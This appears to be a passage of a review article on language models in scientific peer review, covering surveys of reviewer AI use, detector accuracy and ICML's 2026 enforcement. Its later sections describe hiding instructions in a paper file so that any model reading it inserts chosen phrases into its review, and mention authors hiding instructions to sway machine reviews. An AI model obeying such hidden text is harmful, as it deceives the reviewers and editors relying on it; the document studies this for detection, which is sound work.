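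King and Worthington concede some of this. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports their warning that widespread use of AI could narrow the perspectives in research and concentrate influence in a few providers, though they measured neither effect. They also did not follow how authors revised their papers or test editors' decisions to accept or reject, and they want more evidence from outside the social sciences and outside rapidPeer, the Harvard service that supplied their papers. They declare an interest because they helped create and run rapidPeer, but the service is marketed on its human reviews, which their result does not help to promote.

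In March, Turner and two colleagues proposed that models check the quality of reviews while people judge novelty and feasibility. He now thinks this may have been too cautious for the part of reviewing that helps authors improve a paper. He still wants an accountable person to decide whether a sound paper is important enough to publish. King and Worthington's scheme would leave that decision with the editor but make human reviewers optional.

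### The reviewers that journals actually get

Supporters of both limited and full machine review compare it with human review as it is today. Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that a fair test compares today's systems with today's reviewing, rather than older models with an ideal reviewer. Bloom says the alternative to a machine is the median reviewer, who is tired, overburdened and unpaid. King and Worthington used a tougher standard. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that they wanted human reviewers at their best, so their result, if it holds up, should hold more easily against the median reviewer.

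Ordinary peer review has a poor record. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite typical waits of 9 to 18 months from submission to publication, depending on the field. At five Elsevier journals, the share of invited reviewers who agreed to review fell from 43.6% in 2010 to 30.9% in 2017. Agreement between reviewers of the same manuscript averages about 0.17 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a 1998 experiment, researchers planted eight weaknesses in a paper's design and analysis. Reviewers found two of them on average, and 16% found none. Later attempts to train reviewers brought small improvements that didn't last.

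The comparison is fair, but it supports replacing reviewers more than it supports assisting them. If most of the delay comes from recruiting reviewers, a tool that helps them write faster will save little time, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether such tools speed up decisions. Dispensing with human reviewers for most papers would save far more. It is also unclear whether low agreement between reviewers is a fault. Two reviewers who each find a different real flaw may disagree about the paper, and the editor is better off for having asked both.

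The human baseline is also changing. Much of this evidence predates ChatGPT, and a journal that asks for a human review today may get one that a chatbot helped write. Anyone comparing machines with actual reviewing now has to decide whether to count these chatbot-assisted reviews.

### Errors that repeat

The best objection to this line of argument comes from Baumann and colleagues, who note that human errors partly cancel out when reviews are combined, while models tend to repeat theirs. Comparing one machine review with one human review misses this difference.

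Suppose each reviewer has a one-in-four chance of finding a given flaw, as in the 1998 experiment. If three reviewers look for it independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. A model that catches half of all flaws finds twice as many as any one of these reviewers. But if it always misses the same half, running it three times still catches only 50%, which is less than the three reviewers catch together. Real reviewers do somewhat worse than 58%, because some flaws are hard for everybody to see.

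False objections can repeat too. If one reviewer in ten wrongly believes that a sound statistical method is invalid, at least two of a paper's three reviewers will share that belief about 3% of the time, and unlucky authors can try another journal. But if a widely used model makes the same mistake, authors will face it at every journal that relies on the model, and it will make sense for them to stop using the method.

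Some evidence suggests that models' reviews converge. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviews of the same paper overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviews, and concluded that a panel of AI reviewers would probably reduce the diversity of perspectives. The overlap includes both correct and mistaken criticisms, so it does not measure how often models make the same mistakes.

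Porsdam Mann and colleagues have two replies. The first is that human errors aren't so varied either, and averaging over three reviewers doesn't remove a bias that all three share. At a leading computer science conference where reviewers could see who had written each paper, the odds of a favourable recommendation were 1.63 times as high for papers by famous authors, 1.58 times for papers from prestigious universities and 2.10 times for papers from prestigious companies.

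Their second reply is that repeated errors are easier to find and fix. An auditor can give a model thousands of copies of a manuscript that differ only in the author's name or institution, see whether the scores change, and have the developer correct the bias for every future paper. Nobody can do that with a journal's reviewers. The method works well when the auditor knows the right answer, as with names, which shouldn't affect the score. It works much less well for a model that undervalues strange ideas, because people disagree about which ones deserved better. A journal also can't learn much about a new version of a model from an audit of an old one, which is why Boos wants journals to record the exact version and prompt behind every review.

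Using several models is another partial remedy. Boos's scheme uses three, but Boos concedes that models trained on overlapping data may share blind spots. King and Worthington's second, private prompt would add even less independence if the journal ran it on the same model as the first prompt.

### Where the three views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether authors are owed a human reader. Much of the rest depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

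Journals and conferences can keep language models out of peer review only if reviewers follow the rules or organizers can enforce them. If reviewers use chatbots anyway and nobody can reliably tell, a ban mainly restrains honest reviewers, and Frontiers' case for open use becomes hard to resist. Hidden use is a much weaker reason to allow any use of the models if bans do work.

The case for full machine review depends most on whether its criticisms are true and important. Limited help can be useful despite a fair number of mistakes if someone checks the output, but a reviewer who has to investigate too many false alarms will save no time.

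Even if each machine review were better than the human report it replaced, the reviews could be worse as a collection. A reviewer who asks a model to check a finished report adds little to this risk, but having most journals use the same few models would add a great deal.

Finally, authors may be able to manipulate the reviews. Boos's software can strip out hidden instructions, but not wording that happens to make a model's review more favorable. A human reviewer is some protection against both, but only if they have read the paper and not just the machine's account of it.

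## How often reviewers use language models

Published figures for how many reviewers use language models run from about 2% to over 60%, largely because researchers count different things. Surveys count people who say they have used AI. Statistical estimates for a whole conference measure how much of the review text came from language models. Detectors estimate from a review's wording whether a language model wrote it, so their figures are for the number of reviews.

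Surveys and detectors can give different rates of AI use and both be correct, because surveys count reviewers while detectors count reports. Suppose ten reviewers write five reports each, and five of the reviewers each let a chatbot write one whole report. A survey of whether reviewers have ever used AI would find 50%, but a perfect detector would find five machine-written reports out of 50, or 10%.

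### What reviewers say they do

Frontiers surveyed 1,645 active researchers in May and June 2025. Its press release *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) reports that 53% of reviewers use AI. The survey question, reproduced in Frontiers' white paper *Unlocking AI's Untapped Potential* (2025), was "How often do you use AI tools when peer reviewing articles?" The 53% seems to include everyone who gave an answer other than "never", because the white paper adds that regular use remains limited. *AI in peer review* (2025), Frontiers' guide for early-career researchers, describes the 53% as reviewers who have tried AI.

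The guide also reports that 61% of reviewers with up to five years' experience use AI "regularly", compared with 45% of those with more than 15 years. These figures are more likely the shares who use it at all, since they fall on either side of 53%. The press release's figure of 87% for early-career researchers is higher because it covers AI use in any part of their work, not just reviewing.

*New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), from the US standards body NISO, states that reviewers' use of AI more than doubled in a year. NISO took the survey's 24% figure as the share of reviewers who had used AI for reviewing in 2024. In the white paper, however, 24% is the share who increased their AI use over the past year. Some of them may have used it before, so the figure doesn't show how many reviewers used AI in 2024 or how fast use grew.

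Reviewers' use of AI varied more by region than by experience. In China 77% of reviewers used it and in Africa 66%, compared with 46% in Europe and 31% in North America. Frontiers' overall figure therefore depends heavily on where its respondents were from. For European and North American respondents alone, it would be between 31% and 46%.

NISO reports that 59% used AI to write reports, 29% to summarize findings and 28% to flag misconduct. These must be shares of the reviewers who used AI, since only 53% of all reviewers used it at all. That means about 31% of all reviewers had used AI in writing a report. The guide gives a figure of around 19% for using AI to examine methods, statistics or the logic of an argument. If that is also a share of users, about one in ten of all reviewers used AI this way.

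For IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), the physics publisher asked 348 researchers whether they had ever used any AI tools to support them with peer review, and 113 (32%) said yes. It then asked those 113 what they had done, allowing several answers:

| Use | Respondents | Share of all 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the flow and grammar of a finished review | 73 | 21% |
| Digesting or summarizing the article | 46 | 13% |
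| Translating a review into English | 30 | 9% |
| Turning a simple review or list of points into a longer one | 15 | 4% |
| Requesting a review from part of the article | 6 | 2% |
| Requesting a review from the full article | 6 | 2% |

Another 24 gave other answers. These figures suggest that few reviewers have a model do the whole review, while many use one to improve their English. But people admit more readily to fixing their grammar than to having a chatbot write their report. *How is AI used in peer review?* (Feetham-Walker, 2025) also explains that IOP Publishing forbids reviewers to use generative AI to write any part of a report, so most of these respondents were telling a publisher about something it bans. The 2% is therefore best read as a minimum. Kim and colleagues found that 22.5% of surveyed reviewers at ICML 2026 admitted using a model under an outright ban.

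Other features of the surveys could push the figures up. Researchers interested in AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The term "AI tools" also covers more than language models: IOP's respondents named Turnitin, which checks for plagiarism, and Connected Papers, which maps related work. With 348 respondents, the 32% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

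IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025 Discussion* (2025) contrasts the 32% with the 12% in a 2024 survey by the publisher Wiley, and suggests that either the passage of time or the habits of physical scientists could explain the gap. The IOP and Frontiers surveys ran in the same year, so the gap between their results more likely comes from differences in region, field and how each publisher found its respondents.

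### Estimating a whole body of text

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimates how much review text came from language models by tracking word frequencies across thousands of reviews. Models use some words much more often than people do, so the size of any increase in those words indicates how much of the text came from models. The method doesn't depend on reviewers admitting that they used a model, or on judging whether any single review was machine-written.

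The method treats the observed text as a mixture, in which α is the machine-written share:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × machine frequency

In an invented example, a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences, 5% of model-written sentences and 1.5% of sentences in this year's reviews. If α is the share of review sentences written by a model, then 1.5 = (1 − α) × 1 + α × 5, so 0.5 = 4α, and α is 0.125, or 12.5%. An estimate from one word would be unreliable, so the method uses the whole vocabulary. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) describes how the method assigns each word one probability in human text and another in machine text, then finds the α that makes the observed text most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation.

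The invented example also shows why such an estimate can be good for a conference but useless as evidence against an individual reviewer. Among 100,000 sentences, the suspicious word would appear in 625 of the 12,500 written by a model and 875 of the 87,500 written by people, so people would have written most of the sentences that contain it.

Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at several AI conferences. The estimate was 10.6% for ICLR 2024, and it was highest at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They found no significant evidence of ChatGPT use in reviews for the Nature portfolio of journals. These results are now out of date, since reviewers wrote the ICLR 2024 reports in late 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release.

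"Modified" here means changed beyond basic spelling and grammar, the definition given in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which extends the method. The estimates therefore leave out the lightest polishing and are lower bounds on how many reviewers used a model for anything.

These figures can be too high or too low as estimates of substantial use. Suppose people pick up the word that the model overuses and start using it in 1.3% of their own sentences. The true α in the example would then be 0.2/3.7, or about 5%, far below the estimated 12.5%. If reviewers have instead switched to a newer model that uses the word in only 3% of sentences, the true α would be 0.5/2, or 25%, twice the estimate. Anyone using the method years later has to re-estimate both frequencies, and the human one is hard to estimate when nobody knows which recent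 reviews were written by humans.

Sharma and colleagues applied the method to single reviews, counting a review as machine-aided if its own α exceeded 15%. At ICLR 2025, the latest conference they studied, 26.65% of reviews passed that mark, nearly double the share a year before, compared with 3.31% of papers. Many of these reviews may be mostly human-written, so the figure doesn't conflict with a lower share of machine-written text. Estimates for single reviews are also noisier than those for a whole conference, because one review contains few of the words that help identify machine text. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed reviews written with Claude or Gemini, because their reference text came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

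### Labels on ICLR reviews

Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on human reviews from 2021 and on imitations by a DeepSeek model. They ran it on reviews of about 500 ICLR papers from each later year. It flagged two of 1,937 reviews from 2022 and none from 2023, but 7.32% of those from 2024 and 19.99% from 2025. They expect these figures to understate AI assistance, because the detector was designed to find reviews with strong machine characteristics and little human editing. All its machine examples came from one model and one prompt, so it may be worse at recognizing reviews generated with other models or prompts.

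The best-known figure comes from the detection company Pangram, which analysed the ICLR 2026 reviews after Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, offered a bounty for the analysis. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the company's software labelled 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews as fully machine-generated and found some AI involvement in over half. As a check, Pangram ran the same software on the 2022 reviews, and it labelled none as fully machine-generated. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from a high figure, but other researchers can test its labels on the same reviews.

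ICLR allowed reviewers to use models for spelling and grammar, so many of the reviews in Pangram's "over half" figure broke no rule. Pangram's 21% figure is closer to the share that broke the rules.

For *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) collected 125,850 ICLR 2027 reviews eight days after they became public in November 2026. Gusev ran two detectors of AI-generated text, MELD and GigaCheck, each set to flag only one in 1,000 reviews from before 2023. MELD flagged 62.7% of the collected reviews and GigaCheck flagged 16.8%.

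The estimates for ICLR agree quite well at first but later diverge. Reviewers write their reports in the autumn before the conference, so the 2027 column covers reviews written in autumn 2026.

| Estimate | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Substantially modified text | 10.6% | – | – | – |
| Shen and Wang | Reviews labelled machine-generated | 7.3% | 20.0% | – | – |
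| Sharma and colleagues | Reviews with α above 15% | – | 26.7% | – | – |
| Emi | Reviews labelled fully machine-generated | – | – | 21% | – |
| Emi | Reviews with any AI involvement | – | – | Over half | – |
| Gusev, using GigaCheck | Flagged reviews | 5.8% | 15.9% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Gusev, using MELD | Flagged reviews | 6.1% | 17.8% | 44.6% | 62.7% |

Four methods with different training data estimated that between 16% and 27% of reviews in 2025 contained a lot of machine-generated text. Their agreement is fairly good evidence that the true share was about a fifth. After 2025, the share flagged by one detector more than tripled, while the share flagged by another barely changed.

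Part of the gap comes from how the detectors treat partly machine-written text. *MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) scores every word or piece of a word and then averages only the most machine-like quarter, so a few machine-written passages can get a whole review flagged. When Gusev had a model polish human reviews while keeping every point, MELD flagged 39.5% of them and GigaCheck flagged 7.7%. The share of reviews MELD flags is therefore more comparable to Pangram's "over half", and the share GigaCheck flags to Pangram's 21%. If reviewers had mostly taken up polishing since 2025, MELD's share would rise much faster than GigaCheck's.

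Polishing of the kind Gusev tested can't fully explain why MELD flagged 62.7% of the ICLR 2027 reviews. In the same tests, MELD flagged every review that a model had written from the paper alone, and GigaCheck flagged 65.6% of those written by a mix of five models. If these rates held for real reviews, at least 38% of the ICLR 2027 reviews would have to be machine-written to produce MELD's figure, even if reviewers had polished all the others. GigaCheck should then have flagged about 30% of the reviews, but it flagged just over half that many.

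So at least one detector behaves differently on real reviews than it did in the tests. Reviewers may use newer models that GigaCheck often misses, or let a model rework their text more heavily than in Gusev's tests. MELD may also flag too much. Gusev warns that its developers trained it on peer reviews from unnamed sources. If that training data included the older reviews used to set the threshold, the threshold is too low and the later rates are too high. The 16.8% is probably a minimum for heavy use, and the fact that it has stayed flat is poor evidence that such use has levelled off. The 62.7% is better read as a rough estimate of how many reviews involved a model at all than as the share that a model wrote.

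According to ICLR, its organizers ran two detectors on reviews for 2026 and notified area chairs only of those that both had flagged as entirely machine-generated. Requiring both detectors to agree greatly reduces the number of flagged reviews. Among the 415,248 reviews from 2023 onward in Gusev's collection, both detectors flagged 12.2%, while at least one flagged 39.2%.

A label based on a review's wording also can't show who did the thinking. When Gusev had a model rewrite human journal reviews from an outline of their points, MELD flagged 99.2% of the results and GigaCheck 92.1%. A reviewer who reads the paper, notes eight objections and has a chatbot turn them into paragraphs will look much like one who never opened the file. At IOP, 15 respondents described something like the first practice. Counting even the reviews labelled "fully machine-generated" therefore overstates how often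 reviewers outsource their judgement. The same labels miss reviewers who ask a model for a paper's weaknesses and write them up in their own words, because, as Gusev points out, the text is still human. Nobody knows how common that is, so we can't tell how far the two errors offset each other.

### Other fields, and grants

ICLR may be an unusually bad case, because its reviewers know language models better than most scientists do and were under pressure. In the 2026 round, they each had five papers to review in two weeks, according to *Nature*, as cited in Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*.

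Reviewers for *Nature Communications* started using language models later. Shen and Wang's detector flagged none of 348 reviews there in 2022, one of 287 in 2023, eight of 460 in 2024 and 50 of 406 (12.32%) in 2025. They note that Liang and colleagues, who found no sign of language model use at Nature journals, had only reviews from before 2024. They also place the sharpest rise in the last quarter of 2024, but eight flagged reviews in the whole year are too few to support such a precise date.

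The two figures for 2025, about 20% at ICLR and 12% at *Nature Communications*, cover different periods. ICLR's reviewers wrote their reviews in late 2024, while the journal's figure covers reviews from the calendar year 2025. The eight-point difference therefore understates how far the journal was behind ICLR.

Gusev's collection reaches further into physics, medicine, biology and geoscience:

| Venue | Years | Flagged by MELD | Flagged by GigaCheck |
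|---|---|---|---|
| PLOS journals | 2024–26 | 31.4% | 22.9% |
| F1000 and sister platforms | 2024–26 | 29.3% | 22.5% |
| Copernicus journals, largely geoscience | 2024–26 | 21.3% | 6.9% |
| *BMC Medicine* | 2024–25 | 16.9% | 12.9% |
| SciPost, largely physics | 2024–26 | 11.5% | 3.1% |
| NeurIPS | 2025 | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| ICML | 2026 | 51.5% | 30.2% |

Machine text is clearly common well outside computer science, and on these figures it is rarest in SciPost's physics reviews. The ranking of the other fields depends on the detector. MELD flagged reviews at ICLR 2027 at twice the rate of those at the PLOS journals. GigaCheck flagged more at the PLOS journals (22.9%) than at ICLR (16.8%), even though the PLOS figure includes earlier years, when use was presumably lower. Rates also vary within a field. MELD flagged 35.5% of reviews at ICML 2025 but 18.6% at NeurIPS 2025, although the two conferences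 draw on much the same researchers.

Most of the journals, along with NeurIPS and ICML, publish reviews mainly or only for accepted papers. Pangram found that machine-written reviews at ICLR gave somewhat higher scores. If that holds elsewhere, machine-written reviews will be overrepresented among published ones, and these rates will be somewhat higher than the rates for all submissions.

None of these figures applies to grant review. Frontiers asked its respondents about reviewing articles, and IOP's list of uses also covered articles. Funders' critiques are private, so outside researchers can't run a detector on them as they did on ICLR's reviews. A funder could run one itself. It could also use the mixture method to compare critiques from before and after ChatGPT's release, which would estimate the rate for the whole programme without accusing any reviewer.

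## Whether machine-written reviews can be detected

A few mislabelled reviews barely change an estimate of how common machine-written reviews are, but in a disciplinary case each one wrongs somebody. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, point out that NeurIPS had over 75,000 reviews in 2025, so a false positive rate of 0.1% could mean 75 wrongful accusations.

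Conference organizers can run a detector on the finished review, but its result is based only on the review's style. They can also hide an instruction in the paper that makes a language model leave a mark in any review it writes. The mark is evidence that someone gave the paper to a model, whatever the review's style.

### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. Language models build sentences out of likely words, so another model can usually predict their text more easily than a person's. The simplest such detector, LogLikelihood, runs the review through a language model, records the probability of each word given the words before it, and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. The average is about −0.7 if every word has a probability of 0.5, and about −3.0 if every word has a probability of 0.05. The detector flags a review as machine-written if its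 average is above a chosen threshold.

People also write predictable sentences, especially in reviews, and technical terms can make any text look unpredictable. Fast-DetectGPT therefore compares the probability of each word with the probabilities of other words that could have appeared there. Binoculars compares how improbable the actual words are under one model with how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first. These detectors need no examples of machine-written reviews, but they tend to do worse when the model that wrote the text differs greatly from the one scoring it.

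Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, are classifiers that learn from examples. Pangram's developers train it on human-written texts paired with close counterparts written by a language model. Because the paired texts match in subject and form, a neural network can tell them apart only by learning differences in how people and models write. The developers then find texts the network misclassifies and train it further on those. A classifier can pick up writing habits that no simple measure of predictability would reveal, but it may fail on models or kinds of writing missing from its training.

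### A test on 50,156 reviews

Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on reviews whose origin they knew. They started with 3,499 human reviews of 1,086 papers from machine-learning and language-processing conferences held in 2017 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. They then had language models produce reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input. For some reviews, the model received only the paper and the conference's reviewing guidelines, and for others it also received general advice on how to review. Other reviews were made by having a model extract the key points from a human review and then expand them. For the polished reviews, the model was told to improve the writing of a complete human review without changing the content.

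An easier set of 18,122 reviews came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with one prompt for each kind of review. A harder set of 26,535 came from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with at least four prompts for each kind. Another 2,000 reviews had gone through software designed to disguise machine text.

The table shows what share of the harder set, and what share of the human reviews, each detector labelled machine-written. Pangram and GPTZero can also label a review "mixed". Saha and colleagues counted mixed reviews as human to give reviewers the benefit of the doubt.

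| Origin of the review | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT | LogLikelihood | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, from the paper and guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% | 46.0% | 21.6% |
| Model, with added reviewing advice | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% | 40.9% | 22.3% |
| Model, expanding a person's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% | 30.5% | 14.1% |
| Person, polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
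| Person alone | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Pangram detected 98.3% of the fully machine-written reviews (those in the first two rows) and flagged no human-written ones. Fast-DetectGPT detected nearly all of the fully machine-written reviews in the easier set but only about 70% in the harder one. LogLikelihood and Binoculars almost never flagged human-written reviews that a model had only polished, but they missed more than half of the fully machine-written ones.

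Pangram's perfect score on human reviews may slightly overstate its accuracy, because the old reviews have been online for years and the company may have trained on them. Pangram estimates that it wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000, which would still be low enough for most purposes. The main difficulty is classifying the polished reviews.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a conference allows AI polishing but bans machine-written reviews, and runs Pangram on 10,000 reviews. The mix of reviews below is invented, but the rates are from the test.

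| Reviews | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 2,000 | 98.3% | 1,966 |
| Polished | 3,000 | 3.1% | 93 |
| Human | 5,000 | 0.0% | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | – | 2,059 |

Of the 2,059 flagged reviews, 93 (4.5%) are by reviewers who followed the rules. The labels are accurate enough to help an area chair decide which reviews to read more carefully, but not for a conference to punish people based on the label alone. All 93 had polished their reviews, and many would probably be working in a second language, the group that the permission to polish is meant to help.

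The share of wrong flags also depends on how many reviewers cheat. If only 500 of the 10,000 reviews were machine-written and 7,000 were polished, Pangram would flag about 492 of the machine-written reviews and 217 of the polished ones, so about 31% of its flags would be wrong. The fewer reviewers break a rule, the harder it is to enforce fairly with a detector.

A reviewer's risk of being flagged also depends on which model polished the review. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen 3. GPTZero's rates ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 9.2% for Qwen 3. The conference would not know which model each reviewer had used, so it could not correct for these differences.

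Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion that the writing assistant Grammarly made on 100 human-written reviews, and Pangram labelled 89 of the results human, 11 mixed and none machine-written. They also translated English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back with different software, as a stand-in for reviews first written in those languages. This time, Pangram labelled at least 1% of the reviews machine-written for every combination of language and software.

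Reviewers can also break a rule that allows only polishing without meaning to. Models asked to polish a review sometimes added criticisms of their own when Saha and colleagues attached the paper, didn't explicitly tell the model to preserve the content, or set a generous word limit. Pangram labelled about 20% of such reviews machine-written. Those labels are hard to call simply right or wrong, because the reviewer meant to comply but submitted some criticism from a model.

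Reviews that a model expanded from key points are even harder to classify. The key points averaged 163 words and the finished reviews 679, and the model was given the paper and told to elaborate. Saha and colleagues count these reviews as violations of a polishing-only rule, which seems right, since most of the text and probably some of the argument came from the model. But they also describe the reviews as mixed work, and Pangram labeled only 5.8% of them mixed. Partly for this reason, Saha and colleagues think Pangram's 21% estimate for ICLR 2026 overstates how many reviews were fully machine-written.

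Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot currently enforce rules that let reviewers use language models only for polishing. That holds for automatic penalties based on a detector, but a conference can still use a detector to flag reviews for someone to investigate before anyone is punished. The investigator has little evidence, though, because the reviewer can say that the criticisms were their own and the detector can't show otherwise. Conferences therefore usually act only when they find something they can verify, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required reviewers to disclose their use of models and held them responsible for false or misleading claims however they had produced them, so penalizing a false claim didn't require proof of who wrote it.

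A total ban on LLM use makes wrongful accusations less likely, because polishing a review with an LLM also breaks the rule, and only reviews written entirely by people can be wrongly flagged. But many violations still go undetected. Under a total ban, Pangram would have missed 74.7% of the polished reviews, which it labelled human. GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of them human, but it also wrongly flagged 1% of the reviews that people had written alone.

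The three predictability measures caught none of the machine-written reviews that had gone through the disguising software. Pangram labelled 44.6% of them machine-written and another 48.2% mixed, so it would still catch most of them under a total ban. Honest reviewers who used such software to protect themselves could increase their risk of being flagged. After the software had rewritten polished reviews, the share that GPTZero labelled machine-written rose from 3.0% to 65.6%.

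### Attempts to separate polishing from writing

Organizers have information that a general-purpose detector lacks, such as the paper under review. Saha and colleagues calculated how predictable each review was to a model that had been given the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion. With this context, Fast-DetectGPT caught slightly more machine-written reviews, but the share of polished reviews it wrongly flagged rose from 4.6% to 9.5%. Both kinds of review discuss the paper, so providing its text makes both more predictable.

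The researchers also generated 45 machine reviews of each paper and measured how closely a submitted review resembled them. On average, the resemblance fell as people contributed more, but the ranges overlapped. A classifier based on these measurements wrongly flagged at least 4% of polished reviews and 2% of human ones. A classifier trained directly on peer reviews did better, wrongly flagging 1.4% of polished reviews, as long as the test reviews came from models in its training data. When the researchers left Qwen 3 out of that data, it wrongly flagged 11.5% of the reviews that Qwen 3 had polished. Reviewers switch to new models as they come out, so a conference would have to keep retraining such a classifier.

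In the more recent *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) trained detectors on passages from scientific papers. Some detectors read the text and others read an image of the page. The first versions could answer only "human" or "machine", and they flagged between 17% and 42% of the polished reviews in Saha and colleagues' collection as machine-written, even with a threshold set to flag only one human passage in 20,000. Huang and colleagues then trained versions that could also answer "polished". On the harder set, the version that reads text labelled 2.3% of polished reviews machine-written, and the version that reads images labelled 0.4%. Both still caught more than 96% of the reviews that a model had written, including those expanded from key points, and neither flagged any of the 468 human reviews. At the 0.4% rate, the invented conference would wrongly accuse 12 reviewers instead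 of 93.

Real polishing may differ from the polishing in the test, however. When Huang and colleagues ran the three-answer detectors on recent research papers, the detectors labelled at most 1.1% of passages in any month as polished, but up to 31.1% as machine-written. The researchers suggest that people now ask models to do much more than polish. Ordinary polishing may also differ from what the single rewriting instruction used in training produced, causing the detectors to misclassify some of it. The researchers' online demonstration reports only text that it judges machine-written. A conference would need to test such a detector on recent reviews whose writing history it knew before relying on the 0.4% figure.

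A longer text gives a detector more passages to judge. The NeurIPS position paper track, which takes papers that argue for a viewpoint, allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. It rejected 178 submissions in 2026, or 18.4%, based on the share of each paper's passages that Pangram flagged. Saha and colleagues' 3% false-flag rate does not show that those rejections were wrong. If each of ten passages in a polished paper had an independent 3% chance of a false flag, the chance of five or more false flags would be about one in 185,000. But passages by the same author, polished with the same tool, are not independent, so the real risk could be much higher. Reviews in Saha and colleagues' collection average about 350 words, so Pangram usually has only one passage to judge. A conference could combine all the reviews by one person, but those would not be independent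 either.

### A phrase that only a model would know to use

Organizers can also test for machine-written reviews with a hidden-phrase watermark, because they control the file that reviewers receive. In *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the file that people do not see but a language model reads, telling the model to include a particular phrase in its review. If the phrase appears, the reviewer probably gave the paper to a model and used its output.

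A person might write the watermark phrase by chance, so the organizers draw it at random from a long list. If the list has W phrases and a reviewer who works without a model and never notices the instruction happens to use k of them, the chance that the review contains the chosen phrase is k/W, regardless of the reviewer's style. A style detector may repeatedly flag the same person's reviews because their prose resembles a model's, but with a watermark the organizers draw a new phrase for each review.

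One list that Rao and colleagues tried consisted of invented citations, each combining one of 9,999 common surnames with one of 11 years, for 109,989 possibilities. They checked it against 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024, none of which contained a watermark. The reviews mentioned an average of 0.025 citations from the list, or about 700 in total. Adding up the chances for all the reviews gives 700/109,989, or about 0.6%, as an upper limit on the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false accusation in the whole batch.

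The usual way to control this rate is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of tests. With a limit of 1% and 28,028 reviews, that allows each review a risk of about one in 2.8 million. But even a review that contains only one phrase from the list has a one in 109,989 chance of a false match, so the organizers could never flag any review. Rao and colleagues instead add up the matches that could occur in the actual reviews. If the total is too high, they set aside the reviews or phrases that contribute most, before checking which phrase belongs to which paper.

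This works well only when the watermark is drawn from a long list. Rao and colleagues mixed 100 watermarked machine reviews into the ICLR 2024 collection. With invented citations as watermarks, they caught all 100 at a 1% limit on the family-wise error rate. They caught only 24, even at a 5% limit, when the watermarks came from a list of 1,200 stock opening phrases. Neither method flagged any unwatermarked reviews. However, an invented citation would put a fabricated reference into the review record if nobody removed it.

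The watermark also depends on the model following the instruction to include an invented citation. In the best set-up, a group of models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, did so in 98.6% of reviews. On 52 grant proposals, GPT-4o did so 89% of the time. A funder could test its reviewers this way without showing their confidential critiques to anyone outside.

### ICML puts it to use

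*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML used a version of the method in 2026. For each paper, the organizers drew two phrases from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both in the review. The list allows about 14 billion pairs. A person checked every flagged review to make sure the reviewer had not simply noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

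The organizers put the chance of falsely flagging even one review under the no-use policy at 0.0001. Kim and colleagues report roughly 53,000 reviews under that policy. If each review had contained two phrases from the list, and so one pair, the chance would have been about 0.000004. The higher figure makes sense if ordinary reviews contain several of the phrases. With eight phrases, and so 28 pairs, in each review, the chance would be about 0.0001.

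The organizers flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged, along with everything else those reviewers had written. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers were among the 506. Of these 506 people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for the rejected papers, and the other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

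The same test flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, compared with 1.5% under the ban. ICML did not punish anyone for the reviews flagged under the permissive policy. That was the only defensible choice, because the policy let reviewers use a model to help them understand a paper and to polish their reviews. A reviewer who did both in one conversation could have submitted a review that contained the hidden phrases even though the criticisms were their own. The watermark shows that a model was given the paper and that its words reached the review, but not whether the model or the reviewer judged the paper. Agarwal and colleagues say that a flag is not a judgment of a review's quality or the reviewer's intentions.

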